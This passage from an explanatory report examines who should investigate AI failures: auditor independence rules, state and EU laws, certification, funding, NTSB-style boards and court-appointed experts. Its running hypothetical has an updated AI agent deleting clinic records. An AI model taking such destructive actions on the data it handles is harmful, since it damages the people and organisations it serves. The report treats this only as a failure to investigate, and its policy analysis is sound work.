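Shared beliefs fit least well into the accountants' list. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that evaluators and developers often think alike about the nature of AI risk. If both groups worry mainly about engineered pandemics and loss of control, neither may take much interest in an agent that deletes clinic records. Beliefs can also push an expert towards blaming the developer. A campaigner who has argued for years that hospitals should not use AI agents has no financial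 stake in the case, but may be too quick to accept that the update was at fault. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions about AI, provided those opinions do not decide the finding in advance, but admit that nobody yet has a good way to check this.

Working arrangements can also threaten an expert's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to the model, and whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. An academic with no shares and no friends at the developer still depends on it if she can run her tests only on its computers. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that too much control over the notes and records of evaluators who work inside a developer's offices could undermine their independence,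 or at least make outsiders doubt it.

An expert with no stake in the developer may still have a stake in the dispute. An expert paid by the clinics is independent of the developer but not of the clinics. An engineer at a rival AI company may know the technology very well, but her employer would profit if the developer were embarrassed. To be consistent, supporters of this view must object to these witnesses too.

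### Rules for auditors of AI developers

Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. He and his co-authors propose the strictest rules for the lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit. The lead should hold no direct equity in the company and should disclose indirect holdings. Everyone else on the team may hold shares but should disclose them. Audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting, avoid depending heavily on one client, and publish their financial and advisory ties. People who move between a developer and an audit firm should wait before working on an audit that involves their old employer.

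They allow an exception for recent employees. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, a former employee could join the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The auditor would have to justify the exception and disclose it prominently.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, is stricter about shares. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, evaluators should withdraw from assessing a company if they or an immediate family member own direct equity in it, whatever their role. The standard also bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the company. Canada's AI safety institute likewise asks evaluators to signal potential conflicts when they report results, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

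#### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit duty starts in 2028. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but neither the payment nor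 its amount may depend on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe its methods, and list any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

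The act does not define "financial interest". It bars such an interest between the developer and the audit organisation, but only requires the report to list individual team members' conflicts, which suggests that lawmakers expected some members to have them. An audit firm might therefore comply even if one of its analysts owned shares in the developer, which AEF-1 would not allow. The audit provisions also set no waiting period for former employees, and they let the developer choose its auditor. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

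The Illinois audit would help the clinics very little. It concerns compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could give the developer a clean report without considering accidental deletions. The act gives private parties no right to sue under it. It also exempts the unredacted report, and any working papers that reach the state, from freedom of information requests, so the clinics would have to ask a court to order the developer to produce these documents.

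#### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 has been law since September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented evaluation methods, but developers and deployers do not have to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The technology news site CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

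Connecticut is starting with a small pilot under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer protection law that began as HB 5222. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organisations for the pilot, which a policy institute will evaluate. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot lasts four years and that companies that pass can earn a seal of approval. Fathom, which campaigns for such organisations, quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield on the idea behind the model: the government sets the outcomes, licensed experts check whether a system meets them, and companies volunteer because they want the benefits.

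Kalkar and colleagues describe one benefit of passing verification as "evidentiary support" for the company in civil cases. If the developer had passed in the spring, it could cite this when the clinics argued that releasing the update was unreasonable. The verification would be much less useful for explaining why the agent deleted the records. It might not even cover the model that deleted them, because the developer changed the model on Monday and an assessment of one version does not carry over to an updated one.

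The evidentiary benefit also gives companies a reason to seek voluntary verification, but it makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. A court would need to know who chose the verifier, what it tested and whether anyone from it would be available for cross-examination, which was the obstacle in the OpenAI case.

#### The European Union

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to test them and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and openly for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception was added because evaluators are scarce, and it leaves some models with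 only the developer's own assessment. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors, although the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest online platforms and search engines and not to AI developers as such, has more exact rules. It requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit. The same auditor may not do these audits for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors also need proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. The waiting period reduces the risk that auditors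 will review their own work, and the ten-year limit reduces the risk that they will grow too close to the platform. The Illinois rules on financial interests do not address either risk.

| Rules | Status | Limits on ties | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | No direct equity for the lead auditor; waiting periods; no pay that depends on the result | Others disclose their equity; former staff may do narrow tasks |
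| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Evaluators withdraw if they or close family own direct equity; no pay that depends on the result | Disclosure of conflicts, including financial dependence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit from 2028 for large developers | No financial interest in either direction beyond a fee that does not depend on the result | Competence; conflicts listed; lead auditor signs |
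| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designation for IVOs and a register of auditors; developers need not use them | Assessors must show independence | Expertise and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | State approves up to five organisations | Verified companies gain support in civil cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Evaluators must be external and independent | Qualified evaluators, unless an exception applies |
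| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Compulsory yearly audit for the largest platforms | No related services for 12 months either side; ten-year limit; no fee that depends on the result | Expertise in risk management; technical competence |

None of these rules deals with friendship or shared beliefs, and most concentrate on money, which is easiest to define and check.

### Who would certify competence

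An independent expert can still lack the necessary skills. The clinics' family doctor, for example, has no stake in the developer but doesn't know how to compare two versions of a model. Supporters of independent assessment therefore need a way to identify people who are both competent and independent.

A public register is the simplest method. Courts and customers can use it to see who the auditors are, and the state can remove auditors from it. What else an entry means depends on what the state checks before adding a name. Designation, as in California's SB 813, involves more scrutiny because the organisation has to show how it works. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs and would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

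Standards bodies offer another route to independent expertise. A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should have competent staff and controls on conflicts of interest. Its certificate for the developer would show that the company had suitable procedures for managing its AI at the time of the assessment. It would not show that the update was safe or that the certifier's staff could explain Thursday's deletion.

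Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification for individual auditors, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to renew their certificates periodically, because the technology changes quickly. They also say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Someone who calls herself a certified AI auditor today may have passed a useful course, but no recognised body has tested whether she can investigate a failure.

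Proficiency tests, which Kalkar and colleagues borrow from forensic science, would provide better evidence. The organisers give an examiner a task and check her answer against the one they already know. Where possible, they mix tests into her ordinary work so that she can't tell which cases are tests. In AI, the organisers could plant faults in 40 copies of an agent, some in the model and others in the instructions, and ask each examiner to locate them. If one examiner got 36 right and another 22, a court could compare their skill at locating faults, which it could not do from their degrees alone.

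An examiner who scores well on the test may still be wrong about a real system, because the test contains only faults that somebody knew how to plant, and a real failure may have several causes at once. The first examiner's 90 per cent is her success rate on the planted faults, not the probability that she is right about the clinics. Using a method skilfully also does not make the method valid. Kalkar and colleagues would have one group of institutions certify evaluators and a separate group test the methods. They would also limit each organisation's designation to particular kinds of work. An IVO approved to assess AI tutors in schools, for example, should not automatically be able to assess cybersecurity.

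Someone also has to check auditors' work after they are certified. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether the two reach the same conclusion. This would be closer than certification to how a judge assesses an opinion, because inspectors would examine a particular piece of work. But the inspection would usually happen after people had relied on the report.

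### The small pool of experts

The main objection to requiring independence is that it would disqualify too many of the people who understand the technology. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those developers hire. Many of the best-qualified people own shares from an earlier job, and because several of the companies are private, a former employee often cannot sell her shares at short notice. Under a strict rule, the person examining the deleted records might have no conflicts because she had never worked on anything similar.

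One of several replies from supporters is that an expert who owns shares in the developer should be allowed to take part if everyone is told about the shares. Disclosure keeps her knowledge available and lets the other side ask about her finances. But it does not remove any bias, and a lay decision-maker who learns that an expert owns $50,000 of the developer's stock cannot know how much to discount her opinion. Brundage and colleagues use disclosure for junior members of an audit team but do not consider it enough for the lead.

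Another option is to mix the team. In the records case, a former employee of the developer could set up the comparison of the old and new models, because she knows how the company configures them. A safety engineer with no ties to the company would lead the team, choose the questions and tests, and write and sign the conclusions. The danger is that the lead merely signs work the former employee has done. Brundage and colleagues reply that this can happen under any rules, and cite research in which audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. A signature cannot help if the lead does not understand the work well enough to notice a mistake, so she would need at least one other person on the team who could repeat the comparison.

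The shortage is also worse for some questions. Few people outside AI companies have studied how an update changes a large model's behaviour. But judging whether normal testing would have caught the fault also requires safety engineering, and aviation and medical device companies have trained people in that for decades. Specialists in clinical records are not scarce. Brundage and colleagues would also recruit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Some students will want jobs at the developers they audit, so waiting periods would have to apply to them as well.

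Training more people would enlarge the pool, but slowly. Until then, a strict rule would make experts harder to find, so it should probably apply first to whoever signs the conclusions.

### Separating the payer from the assessor

Evaluators could be paid by someone other than the developer they assess. Taxpayers could fund assessments, but critics would object that the public was covering a cost of doing business. Charities already fund some, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and contribute the first money. A company could then no longer reward a friendly evaluator directly, although it could still stop contributing if it disliked the results.

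Kalkar and colleagues want to make the fund compulsory, by a law that requires companies to pay in advance. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A public or non-profit body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kind of work.
2. A separately governed administrator collects fees from the companies, on a scale that reflects the complexity of each assessment.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
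4. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules chooses among them, first on technical quality and then on cost. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick one.
5. The administrator pays at agreed stages for work that follows the plan. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

Parts of this scheme already exist elsewhere. Companies fund the US accounting oversight board through a compulsory fee, and drug makers have paid fees towards the federal review of their medicines since 1992. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense, and either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content, shows the limits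 of a voluntary version. Meta irrevocably put $130 million into a trust that holds the contracts with the board's members, but the board needs further money from Meta to keep going.

A compulsory fund would deal well with conflicts of interest over pay and future work, since no developer could reward or punish an evaluator by giving or withholding a contract. It would not address conflicts arising from equity, where the scheme relies on evaluators to withdraw, or from friendships and shared beliefs. It would also give the committee that assigns the work a great deal of power. If its members all came from one school of thought about AI risk, they could favour evaluators who agreed with them, even if no company interfered. Kalkar and her co-authors have an interest in the proposal, because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund.

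Little of this system exists. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they wanted progress by the end of the year on alternatives to having the audited company pay. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still described a market in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations. Illinois has written much the same arrangement into law.

The fund could matter most after an incident. An IVO that approved Monday's update before its release would be a poor choice to investigate Thursday's deletion, because it would have to consider whether its own tests had missed the fault. Under the proposed scheme, a protected reserve would pay for incident response and repeat testing, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this spending. The administrator could send a different IVO to the developer on Friday morning, if the law required the developer to let it in.

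## The case for experts appointed by a public body

The clinics' lawyers could hire an expert with no ties to the developer and still get a one-sided opinion, because they can interview several people and call the one who agrees with them. The developer's lawyers can do the same. Supporters of public appointment therefore want a court, a regulator or an investigating body to choose the expert and decide which questions the expert answers.

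Suppose five equally competent people study the deleted records. Three blame the update, and two blame the deployer's change to the agent's instructions. At trial, each side calls someone who supports it. The judge hears one opinion from each side and cannot tell that most of the five blamed the update. This distortion comes from how the lawyers selected the witnesses, so it may occur even if both witnesses are honest and have no financial interest in the case.

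Public appointment can also bring legal powers. A private expert sees only what a contract or a court order allows, whereas some public investigators can enter buildings, take records and decide how to test the evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has all of these powers, so it is an obvious model for anyone who wants a public body to investigate AI failures.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board investigates

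The Board investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 other transport accidents a year. It has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise by making companies and other organisations parties to an investigation, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. An aircraft manufacturer that becomes a party lends the Board engineers who know the aircraft, and they report to the Board while they work on the case.

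The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021) sets out its powers and the parties' duties in Part 831 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its investigators can enter an accident site, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The Board alone decides when and how to test the evidence. A related rule requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and records until the Board takes charge of them. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to keep both the updated system and the version it replaced.

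An organisation can be a party only if its staff, activities or products played a part in the accident and it can provide qualified technical people. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, has a right to take part, and an organisation that the NTSB turns down cannot appeal. Where practicable, a party must send someone who had no direct involvement in the accident. It may not send a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Its representatives certify on an NTSB form that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The NTSB (2024) also keeps the parties' lawyers and press officers out of its nightly progress meetings at the accident site. Witnesses may bring a lawyer to an interview, but the lawyer may not add to their answers or argue for their employer.

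The parties lose influence as the investigation moves from facts to causes. Their engineers help collect the evidence and check the factual reports, which the Board publishes. Each party can then submit its own public account of the probable cause, but it takes no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The Board's members decide the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties cannot address them. In the records case, this process would give the Board much of what insiders know without letting them write the conclusion. The developer's safety researcher could explain the update and correct mistakes about it, and the developer could argue in writing that the deployer's instructions were to blame.

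That conclusion does not go to a jury, because the U.S. Code bars every part of a Board report from suits for damages over the accident. Part 835 of the regulations, the NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), applies the ban to the report that states the probable cause, but not to the investigators' factual reports. Board employees may testify about facts they found themselves that are not reasonably available elsewhere. They may not give opinions, even in a criminal trial. In a damages suit, they testify only once for each accident, either in writing or at a deposition (questioning under oath outside the courtroom). Former employees may appear in court, but they may not give opinions about their investigations either.

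The regulations give several reasons for these limits. Congress wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and to stop it from having undue influence on them. The Board relies on its investigators' opinions when it decides the cause, so an investigator who repeated them in court would indirectly put the Board's conclusions before the court. Testifying would also take up staff time. Because of these limits, litigants have to find their experts outside the Board.

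If an AI board followed the same rules, the clinics could use its test results but would still need an expert who satisfied Rule 702 to interpret them. The rules also protect the parties less than they seem to, because the form that party representatives sign acknowledges that facts from an investigation may later appear in litigation. A developer's engineer would therefore still have a reason to be careful about what she volunteered.

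### The Board and automated driving

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the issues the Board examined, including the limits of the driving system, Uber's supervision of the safety driver and the company's safety culture. The Board's 2019 report found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

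Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's engineers simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The engineers had an obvious interest in that result, but few other people could have produced it, and the Board could judge it alongside the other evidence. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

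Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla running Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation. The Board's chairman complained to the company about an early release of crash data, and Tesla asked to remain a party. Around April 10, without consulting the Board, Tesla issued another statement blaming the driver's inattention for the crash. The NTSB (2018) wrote to Tesla to remove it from the investigation. According to a timeline in Fortune (2018), each side claimed to have ended the arrangement. Tesla said on April 11 that it had withdrawn because it could not accept more than a year of secrecy, and the Board said the next day that it had removed Tesla for releasing information before investigators had checked it.

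ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reported that the Board still expected Tesla to answer requests for data after its removal from the investigation, and that the company remained a party to two other investigations. In 2020 the Board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations, that the driver had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him, and that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective. Tesla's early statement had correctly described the driver's part in the crash but omitted the company's own.

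In June 2026 another Tesla left a road in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed someone inside a house. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's head of AI posted that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Transport Topics, 2026). The vehicle's data support part of each account. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, says that the driver had engaged the software and then overrode it by pressing the pedal to 100 per cent. The data do not show why he pressed it, or whether the software's design made such a mistake more likely. The Board had not yet determined the probable cause, and Tesla was again a party to the investigation.

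The Board is also investigating Waymo, whose driverless taxis have repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

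Someone with only a video of the street would probably blame the software. The message shows that a person also made a mistake, but explaining the mistake requires knowing what the assistant could see and how Waymo trained its assistants. Waymo has that information and is a party. The school district is also a party, and its bus carried its own cameras, so the Board does not have to rely on Waymo for everything. The clinics' technical staff might have a similar role in an investigation of the deleted records, but the clinics' lawyers would not. Waymo and the local police are parties to a second investigation, opened after one of Waymo's cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision but does not state its cause.

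These investigations are slow. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an estimate of 12 to 14 months for the Austin case, and Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* predicted 12 to 24 months for the final report. The radio station Talk1370 reported that the Board has since added an incident from March 25. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, before the Board opened its investigation. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received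 no citations since March. That could be consistent with the incidents after the update if later changes fixed the problem. By the time the Board explains what happened in January, the cars may be running quite different software, and an AI agent's model could change several times in the same period.

### Experts appointed by courts and regulators

Other publicly appointed experts have fewer powers than the NTSB's investigators, but some of them have to face questions from both sides.

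| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Powers | Who may answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigator | The Board | Taxpayers; parties lend staff | Entry, subpoenas and control of testing | Parties, in writing |
| US court-appointed expert | The judge | Usually the parties in civil cases | Only what the court orders | Both sides, by cross-examination and with their own experts |
| English single joint expert | The parties together, or the court if they disagree | The parties | May ask the court for directions | Both sides, usually by written questions |
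| English assessor | The court | Usually the parties, as part of the costs | Advises the judge | Both sides may comment but not cross-examine |
| UK skilled person | The Financial Conduct Authority, or the firm with its approval | The firm | The firm and its contractors must help | The firm, usually on a draft |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The EU | Alerts, and model evaluations for the Commission | The developer, to the Commission |

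Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs court-appointed experts in US federal courts. A judge may ask the parties to nominate experts but can appoint anyone who agrees to serve. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert before and at trial. The judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert.

The best-known use of the rule came in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists, from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology, to assess claims that the implants caused disease throughout the body. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support those claims. Such appointments are rare. Only about a fifth of the federal trial judges who replied to a survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging for the Federal Judicial Center in the early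 1990s had ever made one. A judge has to see the need early and then find a suitable expert. Finding one would be hard in AI because the few qualified people often have ties to developers.

In England, each side can send instructions to a single joint expert, with a copy to the other side, and can ask written questions about the report. The arrangement suits narrow or inexpensive issues, such as what it would cost to rebuild the clinics' records. It is less suitable for deciding what caused the deletion, because competent experts might disagree and the court would hear only one of them. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that a party with good reason to dispute a joint report should normally be able to get a second one.

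Experienced mariners have long served as assessors in cases about collisions at sea, and a machine learning specialist could advise a judge in the same way when two experts disagree about how to compare versions of a model. The parties cannot cross-examine an assessor, but since a 2004 appeal about a collision between the ships *Bow Spring* and *Manzanillo II*, judges have been expected to let the parties comment on the assessor's advice before relying on it.

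Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person" without a lawsuit, and the regulator sets the questions. It could already order a review of an AI system at a bank, but not at an AI developer that is not a financial firm. The public may never see the result. In 2014 the regulator had the consultancy Promontory review how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. The full report became public only in 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it against the regulator's wishes.

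The EU AI Act's scientific panel is the only one of the six designed for AI. It can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate the model. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers concern the developer's compliance and large-scale risks, so the loss of one clinic group's records would be unlikely to involve the panel.

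### Proposals for an AI incident board

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI outside transport. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, partly on the NTSB's model. Kalkar and colleagues survey American laws and bills on IVOs, which mostly concern checking AI systems and developers against set criteria. None of those they describe would create a standing body to investigate why a particular system failed.

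The nearest American precedent in software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government set up in 2022 to study major security breaches. Its members came from government and the technology industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. In 2024 it reported on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and still did not know how the hackers had got the digital key they used. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were studying another Chinese operation. An AI board would be safer from such a decision if it were established by statute, and it would need subpoena powers if developers cooperated less than Microsoft did.

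The board would also have to choose its cases. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it investigates only selected road accidents. AI failures are probably more like road accidents, numerous and often minor. If the board investigated only those that caused deaths or very large losses, the courts would have to handle the clinics' cases without it.

### Finding staff and getting evidence

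In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear plant cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. For advanced AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, and tests that need only a model's outputs, largely to private firms under public oversight. A public body has to hire from the same small pool of people as the developers, however, and usually pays less.

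By their own rough estimate, a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this. They did not measure whether the regimes worked, so their comparison is better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how governments should divide it.

Supporters reply that the NTSB manages with 400 people because it borrows engineers from the parties. But the agency still needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a borrowed engineer is wrong, and the people who have it often come from the industry. John DeLeeuw, who joined the NTSB as a member in March 2026, had been a captain at American Airlines and had represented a party in earlier investigations. His airline experience is useful, but it might also make him sympathetic to airlines. Waiting periods and a duty to withdraw from cases about a former employer would help, as they would for private auditors.

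Public investigators also depend on companies for evidence. The NHTSA (2025) opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses after a media report, then wrote to a safety director at the company for information. Even a subpoena could not recover the agent's instructions from Thursday night if nobody had saved them. When the NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free driving system, it criticised the lack of any federal requirement for cars with such systems to record data, and found that manufacturers did not know enough about crashes involving these systems. For AI, supporters would therefore have to argue for both investigative powers and rules on what developers and deployers must record and how long they must keep it.

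A public body can have its own interests too. A regulator that failed to act on warnings may prefer an explanation that blames the company, and the UK AI Security Institute has had to investigate an incident in its own testing. Separating the investigator from the regulator solves part of this problem. The NTSB does not regulate transport, so it was free to criticise Arizona's officials over Tempe and federal officials over the Ford crashes. But it can only recommend changes. In 2018, its chairman was still urging Tesla to act on recommendations from the investigation of a fatal crash two years earlier.

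### When the neutral expert is wrong

A neutral expert can make a mistake, and a judge who trusts the expert's neutrality may not look for it. In Cecil and Willging's survey, judges who had appointed an expert almost always decided the disputed issue as the expert advised. The experts may have been right, but the judges would probably have followed a mistaken expert too. If the judge in the records case picked one of the five experts at random, the judge would have a 40 per cent chance of getting one who held the minority view, and would not know it.

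NHTSA made an error of this kind about Tesla. In January 2017 it closed an investigation of Autopilot and reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed automatic steering. The figure came from data Tesla had supplied in confidence. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to get the data and published its own analysis in 2019. Most of the nearly 44,000 cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the about 5,700 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. Those cars may not have been typical, so the analysis did not prove that automatic steering was dangerous, but it showed that the data could not support NHTSA's claim.

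One reply is to appoint a panel. If the judge picked three of the five experts at random, the chance that most of them held the minority view would fall to 30 per cent. More usefully, nine out of ten such panels would include both views, so the judge would at least learn that competent people disagreed. Another reply is to let both sides cross-examine the appointed expert and call their own, as Rule 706 does. That brings back the experts chosen by the parties, whom public appointment was supposed to replace, but the judge would have a third opinion to compare with theirs.

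Investigating bodies can also correct themselves. The NTSB could not determine why a United Airlines plane crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, but it revised its report ten years later, after other incidents pointed to a fault in the rudder controls. Parties can ask it to reconsider if they have new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong. An outsider can do this only if the evidence is public, and Quality Control Systems needed about two years and a lawsuit to get Tesla's data.

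## The case for hearing any qualified witness and testing the opinion in the open

Quality Control Systems had no official role when it obtained the data, redid the analysis and corrected the federal regulator's claim about Tesla. Supporters of open testing want expert opinions to be routinely challenged in this way. They would let any qualified person give an opinion, including the developer's employees and shareholders. Witnesses would disclose all their ties, and opponents would challenge their opinions by questioning them and calling other experts. A tie could reduce an opinion's weight but would not exclude it.

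Until 1843, English common-law courts refused to hear witnesses who stood to gain or lose money from the result, and until 1851 most parties to civil cases could not testify on their own behalf. Parliament eventually adopted the view of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had attacked such rules for decades. He accepted that an interest might lead a witness to lie, but argued that a judge who knows about the interest can allow for it, whereas excluding the witness loses the evidence altogether.

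Open testing can also catch errors that independence rules miss. Those rules mostly concern money, but a question about method can expose a mistake that came from friendship, shared beliefs or carelessness. If the developer's expert tested the agent only on very small databases, the clinics' expert can point this out without knowing the reason for that choice. The clinics also have a strong reason to look for the mistake, while perhaps no one reading a neutral expert's report would.

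The US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Daubert*, where it called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions the traditional ways to attack shaky but admissible evidence. Supporters of open testing still want a judge to check a witness's qualifications and methods first, as Rule 702 requires. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows how a judge can do this without ruling on the witness's ties.

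### Musk v. Altman

Musk's side offered four opinions from Stuart Russell. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on them on March 25, 2026.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful, transformative technology | Irrelevant, since Russell did not assess OpenAI's own safety practices | Admitted: it related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
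| AI carries substantial risks without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it | The same | Admitted for the same reason |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Based only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Admitted: he had long experience and cited massive private investment |
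| Risks that nobody adequately addresses could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded: it relied on other people's probabilities and could unfairly prejudice the jury |

OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials. At a hearing on March 13, its lawyers said that his opinions lacked an adequate scientific basis and were only his personal views, Local News Matters reports. The company's written motion called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Critics answered that Altman and Russell had both signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk. The judge found Russell qualified based on his career and did not discuss his pay.

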